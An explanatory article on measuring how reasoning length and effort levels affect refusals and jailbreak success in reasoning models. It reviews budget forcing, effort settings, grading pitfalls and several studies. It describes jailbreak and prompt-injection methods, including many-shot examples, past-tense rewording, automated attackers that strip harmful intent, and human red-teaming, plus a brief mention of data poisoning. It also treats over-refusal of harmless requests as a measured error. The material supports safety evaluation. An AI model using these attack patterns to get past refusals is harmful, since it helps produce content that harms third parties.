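# Measuring harmfulness and refusal at different reasoning budgets and effort levels

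## Setting how long a model reasons and scoring what it answers

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 made the approach popular in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 and many others followed. Developers built these models mainly to do better at mathematics, science and programming, where longer reasoning often produces more correct answers. Because reasoning takes time and money, most of these models let users ask for more or less of it. Safety researchers use the same settings to measure how often a model refuses harmful requests at different amounts of reasoning.

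Longer reasoning could make a model's answers more or less harmful. It may help the model detect that an innocent-looking request hides a dangerous one, but it may also lead the model to justify complying or to write a more competent harmful answer. Experiments have found effects in both directions, and some have found no effect or a trend that reverses as reasoning gets longer. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how evaluators changed the length of the reasoning and what they counted.

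### From prompt to answer

Language models process text in short chunks called tokens. A common word is often a single token, while a rare word is often split into several. The model generates its output one token at a time, basing each on the prompt and everything it has written so far.

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a layout that most reasoning models share. The model emits a marker that opens a thinking block and writes its reasoning trace inside, often trying an approach, checking it and backing out. It then emits a second marker to close the block and writes the answer. The closing marker is an ordinary token that the model can generate at any step. If nobody intervenes, the trace ends when the model generates that token, which gives the trace its natural length. OpenAI says its own models generate from a few hundred to tens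 of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

The reasoning trace can affect safety because the model continues from it when writing the answer, and the trace may already contain a decision to refuse or a half-finished recipe. Evaluators usually cannot read the raw trace of a commercial model because OpenAI does not return it, and Anthropic and Google offer a summary. All three report how many reasoning tokens each response used, so an evaluator can still log the realised tokens.

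### Five ways to change the length

The simplest way to set how long a model reasons is to ask for it in the prompt. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tried three kinds of request: a maximum number of tokens, a maximum number of steps of about 100 tokens each, and a general instruction to think for a short or a long time. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message. This method controls only the wording of the request, not how long the model actually reasons, and a requested budget may have little effect because models are bad at counting their own tokens. In a safety test, the added sentence also becomes part of the request being tested, so a rise in refusals after "think carefully" might come from the hint of caution in the wording rather than from extra reasoning.

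An effort level moves the instruction from the prompt's visible text into a setting. The evaluator picks a level such as low or high, and the model determines how many tokens to use for each request. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Anthropic adds that no level guarantees any thinking on a given request. OpenAI's models likewise spend fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every level. Many harmful requests are short and blunt. A model may well treat an obvious one as a simple query and refuse it after a line or two of reasoning at both low and high effort, in which case changing the setting has little effect.

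Effort can also affect more than the reasoning trace. Anthropic applies it to every output token, including the answer and any tool calls, though on Claude Fable 5.2 it barely changes the length of replies. Effort levels with the same name aren't equivalent across models. Those of Claude Sonnet 5.5 produce different amounts of thinking from those of Claude Sonnet 5.

The API (the interface through which programs send requests to a hosted model) offers two kinds of token limit that are easy to confuse. A thinking budget is a number of reasoning tokens that the provider passes to the model as guidance. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* calls its version a target and warns that the model may stop well before reaching it; Google warns that its models may overshoot or undershoot. An output cap is a hard limit on reasoning and answer together. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the cap doesn't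 change how much thinking the model allocates, so a model can hit the cap while still reasoning and return an empty answer. A careless scoring rule would record that answer as safe because it contains nothing harmful.

Budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced, takes the length out of the model's hands. The evaluator sets a maximum for the trace, a minimum, or both, and then runs the following procedure:

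1. Let the model generate the next token of its trace.
2. If the trace has reached the maximum, append the end-of-thinking marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and go to step 4.
3. If the model tries to end the trace before the minimum, discard its marker, append "Wait" and return to step 1. If it tries to end the trace after the minimum, go to step 4. Otherwise return to step 1.
4. Let the model write its answer.

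In one *s1* example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets two and is about to stop. The procedure appends "Wait", and the model rereads the question and gets three. In their main experiments, Muennighoff and colleagues set the minimum at two, four or six of these interruptions. Accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%, or two more problems, and then flattened. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) uses both a set number of interruptions and a stricter version that appends "Wait" until the trace reaches an exact token count.

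Budget forcing lets the evaluator control the length of the reasoning while the model writes all of its content except the word "Wait", which the evaluator inserts to extend a trace. Because "Wait" encourages the model to doubt what it has just concluded, lengthening a trace adds a prompt to reconsider that shortening does not. On mathematics and similar tasks, *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most, perhaps all, of the apparent benefit to the cut-offs. Stopping a trace early lowers accuracy, and allowing more reasoning then returns accuracy to the level the model reaches without forcing. *Budget Internalization* (2026) found that forced extension made one trained model spend more tokens without restoring any gain from longer reasoning.

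Budget forcing can also set the thinking budget to zero. Ma and colleagues did this by prefilling the thinking block with a single sentence to the effect that the thinking was finished, so the model went straight to its solution. These interventions require access to the model's output as it is generated. Ma and colleagues could not intervene in closed models this way, and most budget-forcing experiments use models with downloadable weights for the same reason.

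The last option is to train a model to follow a stated reasoning length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by giving each of its attempts at a task a numerical reward. Their reward combined a correct answer with adherence to the length stated in the prompt. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar stage in training Naver's model. The developers appended "Think for maximum N tokens" to each task, with N drawn from five values between 1,024 and 16,384. They trained for about 300 steps on a reward for hitting the length exactly, then for about 100 on one that favoured staying under it. At test time, the evaluator again sets only a number in the prompt, and the model still determines where its reasoning stops, but it has now been trained to follow that number. However, this training also changes the model itself.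 Aggarwal and Welleck's reward has no term for harmful requests, so the trained model may refuse more or less than the original for reasons unrelated to the length of any one trace.

| Control | What the evaluator fixes | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request in the prompt | The wording | Whether to follow it, and the length |
| Effort level | A named setting | Tokens per request, sometimes whether to reason at all |
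| API thinking budget | A target for the trace | The actual length, above or below the target |
| API output cap | A hard limit on trace plus answer | How much of the space the trace uses up |
| Budget forcing | The least or greatest length of the trace | What the trace contains |
| Length training | The reward, then a number in the prompt | Where to stop, following a trained habit |

### What the large providers offer now

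By late 2026 the three big commercial providers had all settled on effort levels as the main control.

| Provider | Effort levels | Thinking budget | Output cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max; each model accepts some of these | None in its guide to reasoning models | `max_output_tokens` |
| Anthropic | low, medium, high, xhigh, max; a few models lack the upper ones | `budget_tokens`, on older models only | `max_tokens` |
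| Google | minimal, low, medium, high; Gemini 4 Argon accepts the last three | `thinkingBudget`, meant for Gemini 2.5 | `max_output_tokens` |

Anthropic and Google are phasing out thinking budgets. Anthropic's had a minimum of 1,024 tokens, and Claude 4.7 and later models reject any request that contains one. Google's ranged from 128 to 32,768 tokens on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google now recommends levels for Gemini 3 and later models. An evaluator who measured refusals on an older Claude model at 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens cannot repeat the experiment on a current one, because the only remaining setting is a named effort level.

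Default effort levels can also differ between models. According to Anthropic, a request that doesn't specify an effort level runs at high effort on Claude Opus 5 and at medium on Claude Opus 5.5. Comparing the two models' refusals at their default settings therefore changes both the model and the effort level. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss models accept only low, medium and high, according to the hosting company Tinfoil.

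### Four scores

Once the answers are in, the evaluator has to turn them into numbers. Four are common, and they have different denominators:

- Refusal rate: harmful requests that the model declines, divided by all harmful requests.
- Attack success rate: harmful requests that the model fulfils according to the grader, divided by all harmful requests. Many tests disguise the requests, for instance as fiction or as a coding task.
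- Over-refusal rate: harmless requests that the model declines, divided by all harmless requests.
- Severity: how damaging a harmful answer is, on some scale, averaged over the harmful requests with which the model complied.

The table scores some possible answers to two invented requests, with severity on an invented scale from 1 to 5. The harmful request asks for a text message that looks as if it came from a neighbour's bank, so that she will hand over her password. The harmless one asks how to blow up a photograph to poster size without blurring it.

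| Request and answer | Refusal rate | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank message: the model declines | Counts as a refusal | Failure | Does not apply | No score |
| Bank message: a clumsy text that would fool nobody | Not a refusal | Success or failure, depending on the grader | Does not apply | 1 if it counts as compliance |
| Bank message: a convincing text, with advice on when to send it | Not a refusal | Success | Does not apply | 5 |
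| Poster: the model explains how to enlarge the image | Does not apply | Does not apply | Not an over-refusal | Does not apply |
| Poster: the model declines because of "blow up" | Does not apply | Does not apply | Counts as an over-refusal | Does not apply |

A model that writes a clumsy text for a fraudster has not refused, but it has given almost no help. Answers that are incoherent, off topic or cut short are also neither refusals nor successful attacks, so refusal rate and attack success rate need not add up to 100%. Severity is averaged only over the answers in which the model complies, and the number of those answers can change with effort. A model that complies less often at high effort can therefore still have a higher average severity, if its answers are more useful to an attacker the few times it does comply.

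A sweep over several models and settings easily yields tens of thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so researchers use automated graders. The crudest graders search for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". More often the grader is a second language model, which receives the request, the answer and a written rubric and returns a label or a score. This is fairly safe for mathematics, where the grader can compare each attempt with a reference solution, as Muennighoff and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do. Harmfulness has no reference solution, so the grader must rely on the rubric, and careful researchers check a sample of its labels against human ones. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 5% of safe answers and misses 10% of harmful ones. It would then measure a true attack success rate of 20% as 22%, and a true rate of 10% as 13.5%. Both measurements are too high, but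 the higher true rate still gets the higher measurement, as long as the grader errs equally often at every setting. If it errs more on long answers, and answers grow longer with effort, the measured rate can change with effort even when the true rate doesn't.

### The shapes of a safety curve

A safety curve plots one of these scores against the amount of reasoning. On harmful requests, a higher refusal rate is safer, while a higher attack success rate is less safe. A rising refusal-rate curve means that the model refuses more as it reasons more, and a falling one means that it refuses less. A flat curve could mean that reasoning has no effect on refusals or that the control failed to change how much the model reasoned. A non-monotonic curve changes direction; for example, refusals might rise over the first few thousand tokens and then decline.

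Effort levels on the horizontal axis have an order but no measurable distance between them, so the slope of a line from medium to high means nothing. The number of tokens used is a measurable scale, but if traces run to their natural length, something other than the evaluator made some longer than others. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly, kept only those under a length limit, and found that accuracy fell as the limit rose. They guessed that short traces came from attempts that were on the right track from the start, and long ones from attempts that went wrong and had to backtrack. Similarly, a borderline request might produce both a long trace and a bad answer without the length causing the answer.

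Two settings can never reveal a change of direction, because they yield a single difference. A turn needs one difference upward and one downward, hence at least three settings. Suppose a model's true refusal rates are these:

| Reasoning tokens | 500 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 80% | 90% | 88% | 78% |

Testing only two reasoning budgets can hide a reversal in the trend. Suppose a model's safety score rises by ten points between 500 and 2,000 tokens, then falls by twelve between 2,000 and 32,000. A team that tests the first two budgets will report that reasoning makes the model safer, and a team that tests the last two will report that it makes the model less safe. A third team that tests only 500 and 32,000 tokens will see a two-point drop and probably call it flat. All three will have measured correctly. Comparing a model with its reasoning switched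 on and off has the same limit, and sometimes the product allows only two settings. Google gives the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro only a low and a high level, so testing every level cannot reveal a reversal even if one exists.

Three settings are a minimum and no guarantee. At 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens the same invented model shows a plain decline. Summary statistics can hide a turn as well. The scaling measure in *s1* averages the slope over every pair of settings,

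$$\text{Scaling} = \frac{1}{\binom{|A|}{2}} \sum_{a,b \in A,\; b>a} \frac{f(b)-f(a)}{b-a}$$

where *A* is the set of settings and *f* the score at each. For refusal rates of 80%, 90% and 80% at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, the three slopes are plus ten, minus ten and zero points per thousand tokens. They average to zero, exactly as they would for a model that reasoning does not affect at all.

Noise can cause the opposite mistake, seeing a turn that is not there. With 200 harmful requests and a refusal rate near 90%, sampling error gives a margin of about four points either way, so the step from 90% to 88% in the table could easily be chance, while the fall to 78% probably is not. Measured curves do fluctuate by about this much. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, the accuracy of the *s1* model rises at the fourth "Wait" and falls at the fifth. It would take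 repeated runs, or many more questions, to tell whether that turn is real.

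## The first sweeps in early 2025: o1 and DeepSeek-R1 models

Two of the earliest experiments to vary a model's reasoning and measure the effect on safety appeared in early 2025. In January, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI, where the researchers worked. In February, *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested six small models related to DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI and DeepSeek have since superseded these models, so the percentages don't show how current products behave. The methods have lasted longer, and *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) still uses two of the *SAFECHAIN* settings as baselines.

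### More compute for o1-preview and o1-mini

Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. Longer reasoning traces use more of it. Zaremba and colleagues increased it by requesting more reasoning effort, the same control OpenAI used to improve o1's ordinary performance. They did not train the models against the attacks, and they added defensive instructions only in the image tests. They measured how often attacks succeeded as the attacker put in more effort and as the model used more compute.

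They did not measure compute the same way throughout. Most of their plots use the compute the model actually spent, one comparison uses the compute expected from the requested setting, and a test with human attackers lists five requested levels. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, complained that the paper describes its scaling method only vaguely. The plots for one automated attacker are even harder to interpret because they count the model's compute over a whole series of attempts, which ends at the first success or after 25 tries. If that count is a running total, a model that resists more attempts also accumulates more compute, so compute and robustness would rise together even if reasoning did not make the model more robust.

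The clearest gains came on arithmetic. The model received a problem and an instruction to ignore everything inside a marked passage. The attacker filled the passage with text meant to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In the simplest attack, the passage held many worked examples that all followed the attacker's pattern. Adding examples made the attack more effective, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model used more compute.

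When the attacker wanted the model to multiply its answer by seven, the attack failed at very low compute and succeeded more often as compute increased, but then its success rate fell towards zero. Zaremba and colleagues think the model at first lacked the compute to follow the instruction, since it had to solve the problem before multiplying the answer. Similarly, a little more reasoning might enable a model to fulfil a harmful request that takes some skill, before further reasoning makes it decline.

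Results on other tasks with a definite right answer were mostly similar. When an attacker planted instructions in a web page that the model was reading, more compute brought the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. Images were an exception. A version of o1 with vision classified doctored pictures more accurately with more compute, but McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the attacks' success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest compute shown.

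### Clear rules and requests open to interpretation

It is easy to check whether a model answered 42 instead of solving the problem. On the web-page task, where the attacker wanted the model to output one particular word, human evaluators and the automated grader agreed every time. Answers to harmful requests are harder to grade because even human evaluators often disagree about whether an answer breaks the policy. Zaremba and colleagues give the example of a question about how people in earlier years got away with plagiarism. The model replied with a general survey of methods, which the grader marked as help with wrongdoing, but the researchers read the reply and found nothing illicit in it.

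They compare the problem to a legal system, in which the policy is the law and the model is the judge. A judge with more time makes fewer mistakes in applying a clear law, but extra time does not close a loophole. More formally, they list four conditions for a safe response under attack:

1. The model can separate instructions from the material it is meant to process.
2. A policy exists that settles what is allowed.
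3. The model knows that policy.
4. The model can apply it to unfamiliar cases.

They claim that more compute helps only with the fourth.

Because of this distinction, a safety curve can flatten before the measured attack success rate reaches zero. Suppose an attacker tries 100 rewordings of harmful questions, and for 30 of them the model's policy permits an informative answer that the grader counts as harmful. A model that applies its policy perfectly will have a measured attack success rate of 30%. Extra reasoning could lower the rate from 50% to 30% for a model that often misapplies its policy, but the rate will then stay at 30% however long the model reasons. Someone who sees only the flat part of the curve would conclude that reasoning has no effect on how the model responds to harmful requests.

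### Mixed results on harmful requests

Zaremba and colleagues took their harmful questions from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that pairs such questions with jailbreaks, which are tricks intended to get past a model's refusals. For their first test, they kept 60 questions that clearly violated OpenAI's policies and applied 35 known jailbreaks to each. They scored every answer with the benchmark's grader, averaged the worst tenth of the answers to each question, and then averaged over the questions. This score rose almost continuously as the models used more compute. Because it includes only the worst answers, it resembles the result for an attacker who knows which tricks work best.

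Other attacks using the same kind of question gave different results. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance worked less than 5% of the time, which left little room for improvement. When the researchers put the questions in the past tense, the success rate reached 25% and extra compute brought no visible benefit. An automated attacker that used its failures to rewrite each request was more effective, succeeding within a few attempts at every level of compute. It typically began by removing any sign of harmful intent. The model then answered an apparently innocent question, and the grader compared that answer with the original harmful question.

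Zaremba and colleagues attribute this result to a mismatch between the grader and OpenAI's policies. Wu and colleagues consider the benefit on harmful requests limited. They found similarly flat refusal rates in their own tests of open models and also suggest ambiguity as the reason. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the results and is based on reading samples of the answers. It would be more convincing if the benefit reappeared when people who knew the policy graded the answers.

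There is some evidence that it does. Forty human red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, tried to make o1-preview violate its policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. They did not know which of five compute levels the model was using, and expert judges evaluated the results. The red-teamers continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried each prompt on the other four levels, so each level was also tested on 80 prompts that had succeeded at other levels.

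| Requested compute level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts needed for a success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of the 80 transferred prompts that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, although the number changed little between levels 2 and 4. The transfer results somewhat overstate the advantage of the higher levels. Level 1 was tested only on prompts that had already succeeded against a higher level, while level 5 was tested only on prompts that had succeeded against a lower one. If a higher level takes a stronger prompt to defeat, part of the decline from 36% to 19% comes from this design. The count of attempts does not have this problem, but it is noisy, with 20 successes per level. The higher levels most likely provide a real but moderate benefit, and the table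 shows no fall towards zero like the one on arithmetic.

The experiment also showed that the requested level poorly determines what happens on a single prompt. At each level, the researchers compared the 5% of answers that used the most compute with answers that used a typical amount. Attacks succeeded more often in the high-compute answers at every level except the lowest. Zaremba and colleagues think the model had become stuck in unproductive loops. They also found an attack that raised the success rate and made the models, especially o1-mini, reason much less than requested. OpenAI conceded in its summary that its control over the models' compute "is not perfect".

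Requesting more reasoning made the models safer on average, but the longest reasoning traces at a given setting were associated with worse results. These findings are compatible because a confusing prompt can cause both a long trace and a bad answer. An evaluator who pooled all the answers and plotted safety against the number of tokens actually used would mix the two relationships and could get a curve of almost any shape.

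### Three ways to alter an R1 trace

Jiang and colleagues mainly wanted to build a dataset for training safer reasoning models. Before doing so, they ran an experiment on decoding, the process by which a model generates its output token by token. They used six models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on long reasoning traces. The full R1, with 671 billion parameters, appears only in their default results. They compared default decoding, in which each trace runs to its natural length, with three alternatives:

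- ZeroThink: the evaluator opens the thinking block and closes it immediately, so the model goes straight to the answer.
- LessThink: the evaluator fills the block with one sentence, to the effect that the user has asked for this and the model can answer without much thought. The model then writes the answer.
- MoreThink: the evaluator prolongs the trace by budget forcing, the method of Muennighoff and colleagues, until the model has tried to stop ten times or the trace has reached 10,000 tokens.

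The stopping rule for MoreThink doesn't fix the length, since ten short continuations may end far below 10,000 tokens.

Jiang and colleagues used the 310 questions in the full StrongREJECT set, without its jailbreaks, and 250 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that language models wrote using tactics from real conversations. In the main comparison, the model gave one answer per prompt, always choosing the most probable next token. On smaller sets of 60 and 50 prompts, the researchers sampled five answers per prompt with some randomness.

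Llama-Guard, a language model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, graded the responses. To choose it, the researchers labelled 360 responses by hand and compared several graders with their labels. Llama-Guard matched their labels 88.2% of the time, and searching for stock refusal phrases matched them 70.2% of the time. However, the 88.2% applies only to clear cases, because the researchers had first discarded 88 of the 360 responses, almost a quarter, that they could not classify. The main experiment did not filter out such responses. Zaremba and colleagues encountered the same ambiguity.

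### Less and more reasoning both beat the default

The table gives the share of responses that Llama-Guard labelled safe. The columns run from the shortest reasoning to the longest.

| Prompts | Model | ZeroThink | LessThink | Default | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | R1-1.5B | 95.2% | 71.2% | 19.2% | 31.0% |
| StrongREJECT | R1-7B | 99.7% | 94.2% | 36.4% | 42.2% |
| StrongREJECT | R1-8B | 99.7% | 98.1% | 46.6% | 61.3% |
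| StrongREJECT | R1-14B | 99.7% | 99.4% | 42.8% | 73.2% |
| StrongREJECT | R1-32B | 99.7% | 99.7% | 50.5% | 76.4% |
| StrongREJECT | R1-70B | 99.7% | 99.7% | 55.3% | 86.9% |
| WildJailbreak | R1-1.5B | 92.8% | 68.4% | 48.8% | 61.2% |
| WildJailbreak | R1-7B | 89.2% | 64.0% | 49.6% | 52.0% |
| WildJailbreak | R1-8B | 96.8% | 70.8% | 48.8% | 52.0% |
| WildJailbreak | R1-14B | 97.6% | 81.2% | 54.8% | 57.6% |
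| WildJailbreak | R1-32B | 98.8% | 92.4% | 57.2% | 58.8% |
| WildJailbreak | R1-70B | 98.8% | 94.8% | 67.2% | 73.6% |

The default setting is the least safe in all twelve rows. Taken at face value, the results show that safety falls as reasoning grows from nothing to its natural length, then partly recovers when the evaluator prolongs it. Comparing the default with only one of the alternatives would not have shown this reversal.

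The fall is large everywhere, but the recovery with MoreThink is large only in some cases. On StrongREJECT, MoreThink gained between 6 and 32 percentage points over the default, with the largest gains among the three biggest models. On WildJailbreak, four of the six models gained between 1.6 and 3.2 points, which is four to eight prompts out of 250 and could easily be chance. When Jiang and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt, the average share of safe answers rose with MoreThink for every model. They also counted the prompts for which all five answers were safe. On WildJailbreak, this stricter score did not change for R1-7B and R1-32B, and it fell from 42% to 40% for R1-14B, a difference of one prompt.

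Part of the fall may come from the scoring. Jiang and colleagues say they scored the trace and the answer jointly, so a model that considers dangerous details and then declines can lose credit for its trace. Under ZeroThink there is no trace to penalize. When the researchers graded the two parts separately under default decoding, 22.4% of StrongREJECT responses combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer. Together with the responses in which both parts were safe, 63.5% had safe answers. The comparison is rough because that figure includes the full R1, but it is still more than 30 points below ZeroThink's score in nearly every row, so scoring the trace can't account for most of the difference.

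Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models have a safe "instinct" which a long trace can override, and that MoreThink gives them more chances to reconsider. In one example, R1-8B's trace goes back and forth over a request about an incendiary weapon, then leans more firmly against it after each interruption and ends in a refusal. Both prompt sets contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%, and a high safe score doesn't show that the instinct distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

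### The length of reasoning and the means of changing it

The *SAFECHAIN* experiment changes the amount of reasoning and the text in the thinking block at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The problem is clearest in ZeroThink and LessThink, where the model writes no reasoning of its own. ZeroThink leaves the thinking block empty, and LessThink fills it with one sentence supplied by the evaluator. On WildJailbreak, R1-7B gives safe responses to 89.2% of prompts with ZeroThink and 64.0% with LessThink. The twenty-odd extra tokens are unlikely to have caused this gap through length alone. The sentence implies that the model is going to answer, which probably makes the model more likely to comply.

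The same doubt applies to MoreThink. A gain could come from the extra tokens, from the repeated prompt to reconsider, or from both, and the models that were about to comply are the ones with something unsafe to reconsider. The default is also the only one of the four settings in which the evaluator does not interfere with the trace, so the dip there might reflect the lack of interference as much as a dangerous length of reasoning. In the published version, Jiang and colleagues say that they know of no token count that divides long reasoning from short. They define long reasoning by features such as branching, backtracking and self-correction, and the evaluator's single sentence in LessThink contains none of these.

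Zaremba and colleagues change only the requested effort and insert no text, but they do not explain what the effort control does inside the model. Requesting more effort could make o1 check its policies more carefully as well as write more, and the results would look the same if only the checking mattered. They find that unusually long traces fare worse at most settings, which suggests that the benefit does not come from length alone.

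Separating these causes requires further controls. An evaluator could fill the thinking block with a neutral sentence of the same length as the one in LessThink, or prolong a trace with a word that does not suggest doubt. An evaluator could also cut the model's own traces at several points, so that every token of reasoning comes from the model. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) later did this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*

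## Twelve open models with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens

In July 2025, Wu and colleagues tested whether the gains Zaremba and colleagues reported for o1 also appear in smaller open models. They ran twelve models at budgets from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. The models refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate across that range. But when Wu and colleagues graded the reasoning traces instead of the answers, the models looked clearly less safe at larger budgets.

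### The models and the requests

The models have between 8 and 32 billion parameters. Five are Qwen models from Alibaba, three are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces, and two are versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The other two are STAR-1 models, which are derived from R1 and have extra safety training. Ten of the twelve descend from Qwen models, so agreement among the twelve is weaker evidence than agreement among twelve unrelated models would be.

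Wu and colleagues used budget forcing to both shorten and lengthen traces, so every trace has about the requested length and there is no doubt that the control worked. But at the largest budget, a model that would have refused after 300 tokens has to continue for another 15,700, with repeated prompts to reconsider. They also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a token less likely once it has appeared. The penalty affects more of the model's vocabulary as a trace grows, so long traces differ from short ones in more than length.

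The harmful requests come from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which has ten for each category of harm because earlier test sets had many requests about fraud and few about self-harm. The requests are undisguised instructions. Wu and colleagues used a version with 450 requests in 45 categories; the current version has 440 in 44.

Some of the categories are contentious. Xie and colleagues accept that some developers will want to allow legal advice, for example, which most of the models they tested were willing to give. A refusal rate of 70% therefore doesn't mean that the other 30% of answers were dangerous. Each category has ten requests, so answering all of them in nine permissible categories lowers a model's refusal rate by 20 points.

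The results also depend on how refusal is defined. Xie and colleagues count an answer as fulfilling a request if it gives substantial help, even when it opens with an apology or a warning. Everything else counts as a refusal, including an answer that agrees to help and then offers nothing useful. If a very long forced trace left a model confused, its useless answer would therefore count as a refusal, and so as safe. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label each answer as compliance or refusal. Xie and colleagues trained small graders for this task and considered them satisfactory because they agreed with human labels more than 80% of the time.

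### Little change in refusals

Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of the requests at every budget, and the other models' refusal rates fluctuated only slightly. By contrast, the share of instructions injected into a document that QwQ-32B resisted rose from about 35% with a budget of 100 tokens to about 75% with 16,000.

Wu and colleagues blame the ambiguity of harmful requests, but the lack of a written policy could also explain the difference between their two tests. In the injection test, they told the model in the prompt not to follow any instructions in the document, and they attribute most of the improvement to the model recognising and following that rule. They sent the harmful requests with no accompanying rule, so the model had no written policy to consult however long it reasoned. Repeating the sweep with a short safety policy in front of the 450 requests would show whether the kind of task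 or the missing policy caused the difference.

The 70% figure shouldn't be carried over to other studies. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3-8B complied with 45% of the SORRY-Bench requests, compared with roughly 30% here. Grading and generation settings can shift the rate by that much, so budgets are best compared within one experiment.

### How large a change could go unnoticed

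With 450 requests and a refusal rate of 70%, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{450}} \approx 0.042$$

or about four percentage points either way. The difference between two budgets contains the error of both measurements. If the two samples were independent, its margin would be larger by a factor of √2, or about six points. A model could refuse 27 more of the 450 requests at 16,000 tokens than at 100, and the difference would still be only borderline. A true change of six points would reach significance about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change, the experiment would need one of about eight and a half points.

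So "flat" here rules out a large effect, such as the 40-point rise on injected instructions. It doesn't rule out a shallow curve that rises and falls again, or an effect of four or five points, which would matter in a product with millions of users. Some curves do change direction in this range. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun et al., 2026) found that the success of one data-poisoning attack fell by 12% between 512 and 2,048 thinking tokens, then recovered at 4,096 and above.

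The calculation above is too pessimistic because the samples are not independent: each model received the same 450 requests at every budget. Some requests are easier to refuse than others, and this variation affects both measurements. A paired analysis removes it by comparing each request's outcomes at the two budgets, so only requests whose outcome changed count toward the difference.

Suppose that a model goes from refusal to compliance on 12 requests as the budget grows, and from compliance to refusal on 30. The refusal rate has risen by 18 requests, or four points. Where *b* and *c* are the two counts of changes and *n* is the number of requests, the standard error of the difference is

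$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This gives 1.4 points, and a margin of 2.8 points. The four-point rise is therefore distinguishable from zero, which it would not be with the unpaired margin of six points.

Pairing helps less when more requests change outcome. If 60 requests had changed in one direction and 42 in the other, the net change would still be four points, but the paired margin of error would be 4.4 points and the result inconclusive. Wu and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, so a request can change outcome even at the same budget. Running one budget twice would show how much of the switching is due to chance, and averaging several answers per request at each budget would reduce that random switching.

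Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, show how much a paired test can matter. They compared Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off and on, using at most 1,640 prompts, and found 1.72 points more unsafe answers with it on. Their paired test gave a p-value of 0.0535, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Treating the two runs as independent samples would have given a p-value above 0.2.

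### From no reasoning to some

The smallest budget in the sweep by Wu and colleagues is 100 tokens, so their curve does not cover the step from no reasoning to a little. Most of the change may happen in that step. Jiang and colleagues found that the models they tested were far safer with an empty thinking block than with a natural trace. Ri and colleagues found that the choice between refusing and complying rarely changes after about the first 20% of a trace. If a model's natural trace on a blunt request runs to 500 tokens, the choice is usually settled by token 100. Every budget in the sweep would then fall after the choice, and the refusal rate would stay flat even if the first few dozen tokens had a large effect on it.

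Mao and colleagues tested that step in October 2025 by turning thinking mode off and on in three Qwen3 models. They used 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, the set of disguised requests that Jiang and colleagues also used, and graded the responses with a version of Llama-Guard. Latif and colleagues made the same comparison with four Qwen3 models, most of them smaller. They used prompts from SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, another public set of hazardous prompts, and graded the responses with Claude Haiku 4.5.

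| Experiment | Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |
| Latif and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| Latif and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Latif and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
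| Latif and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

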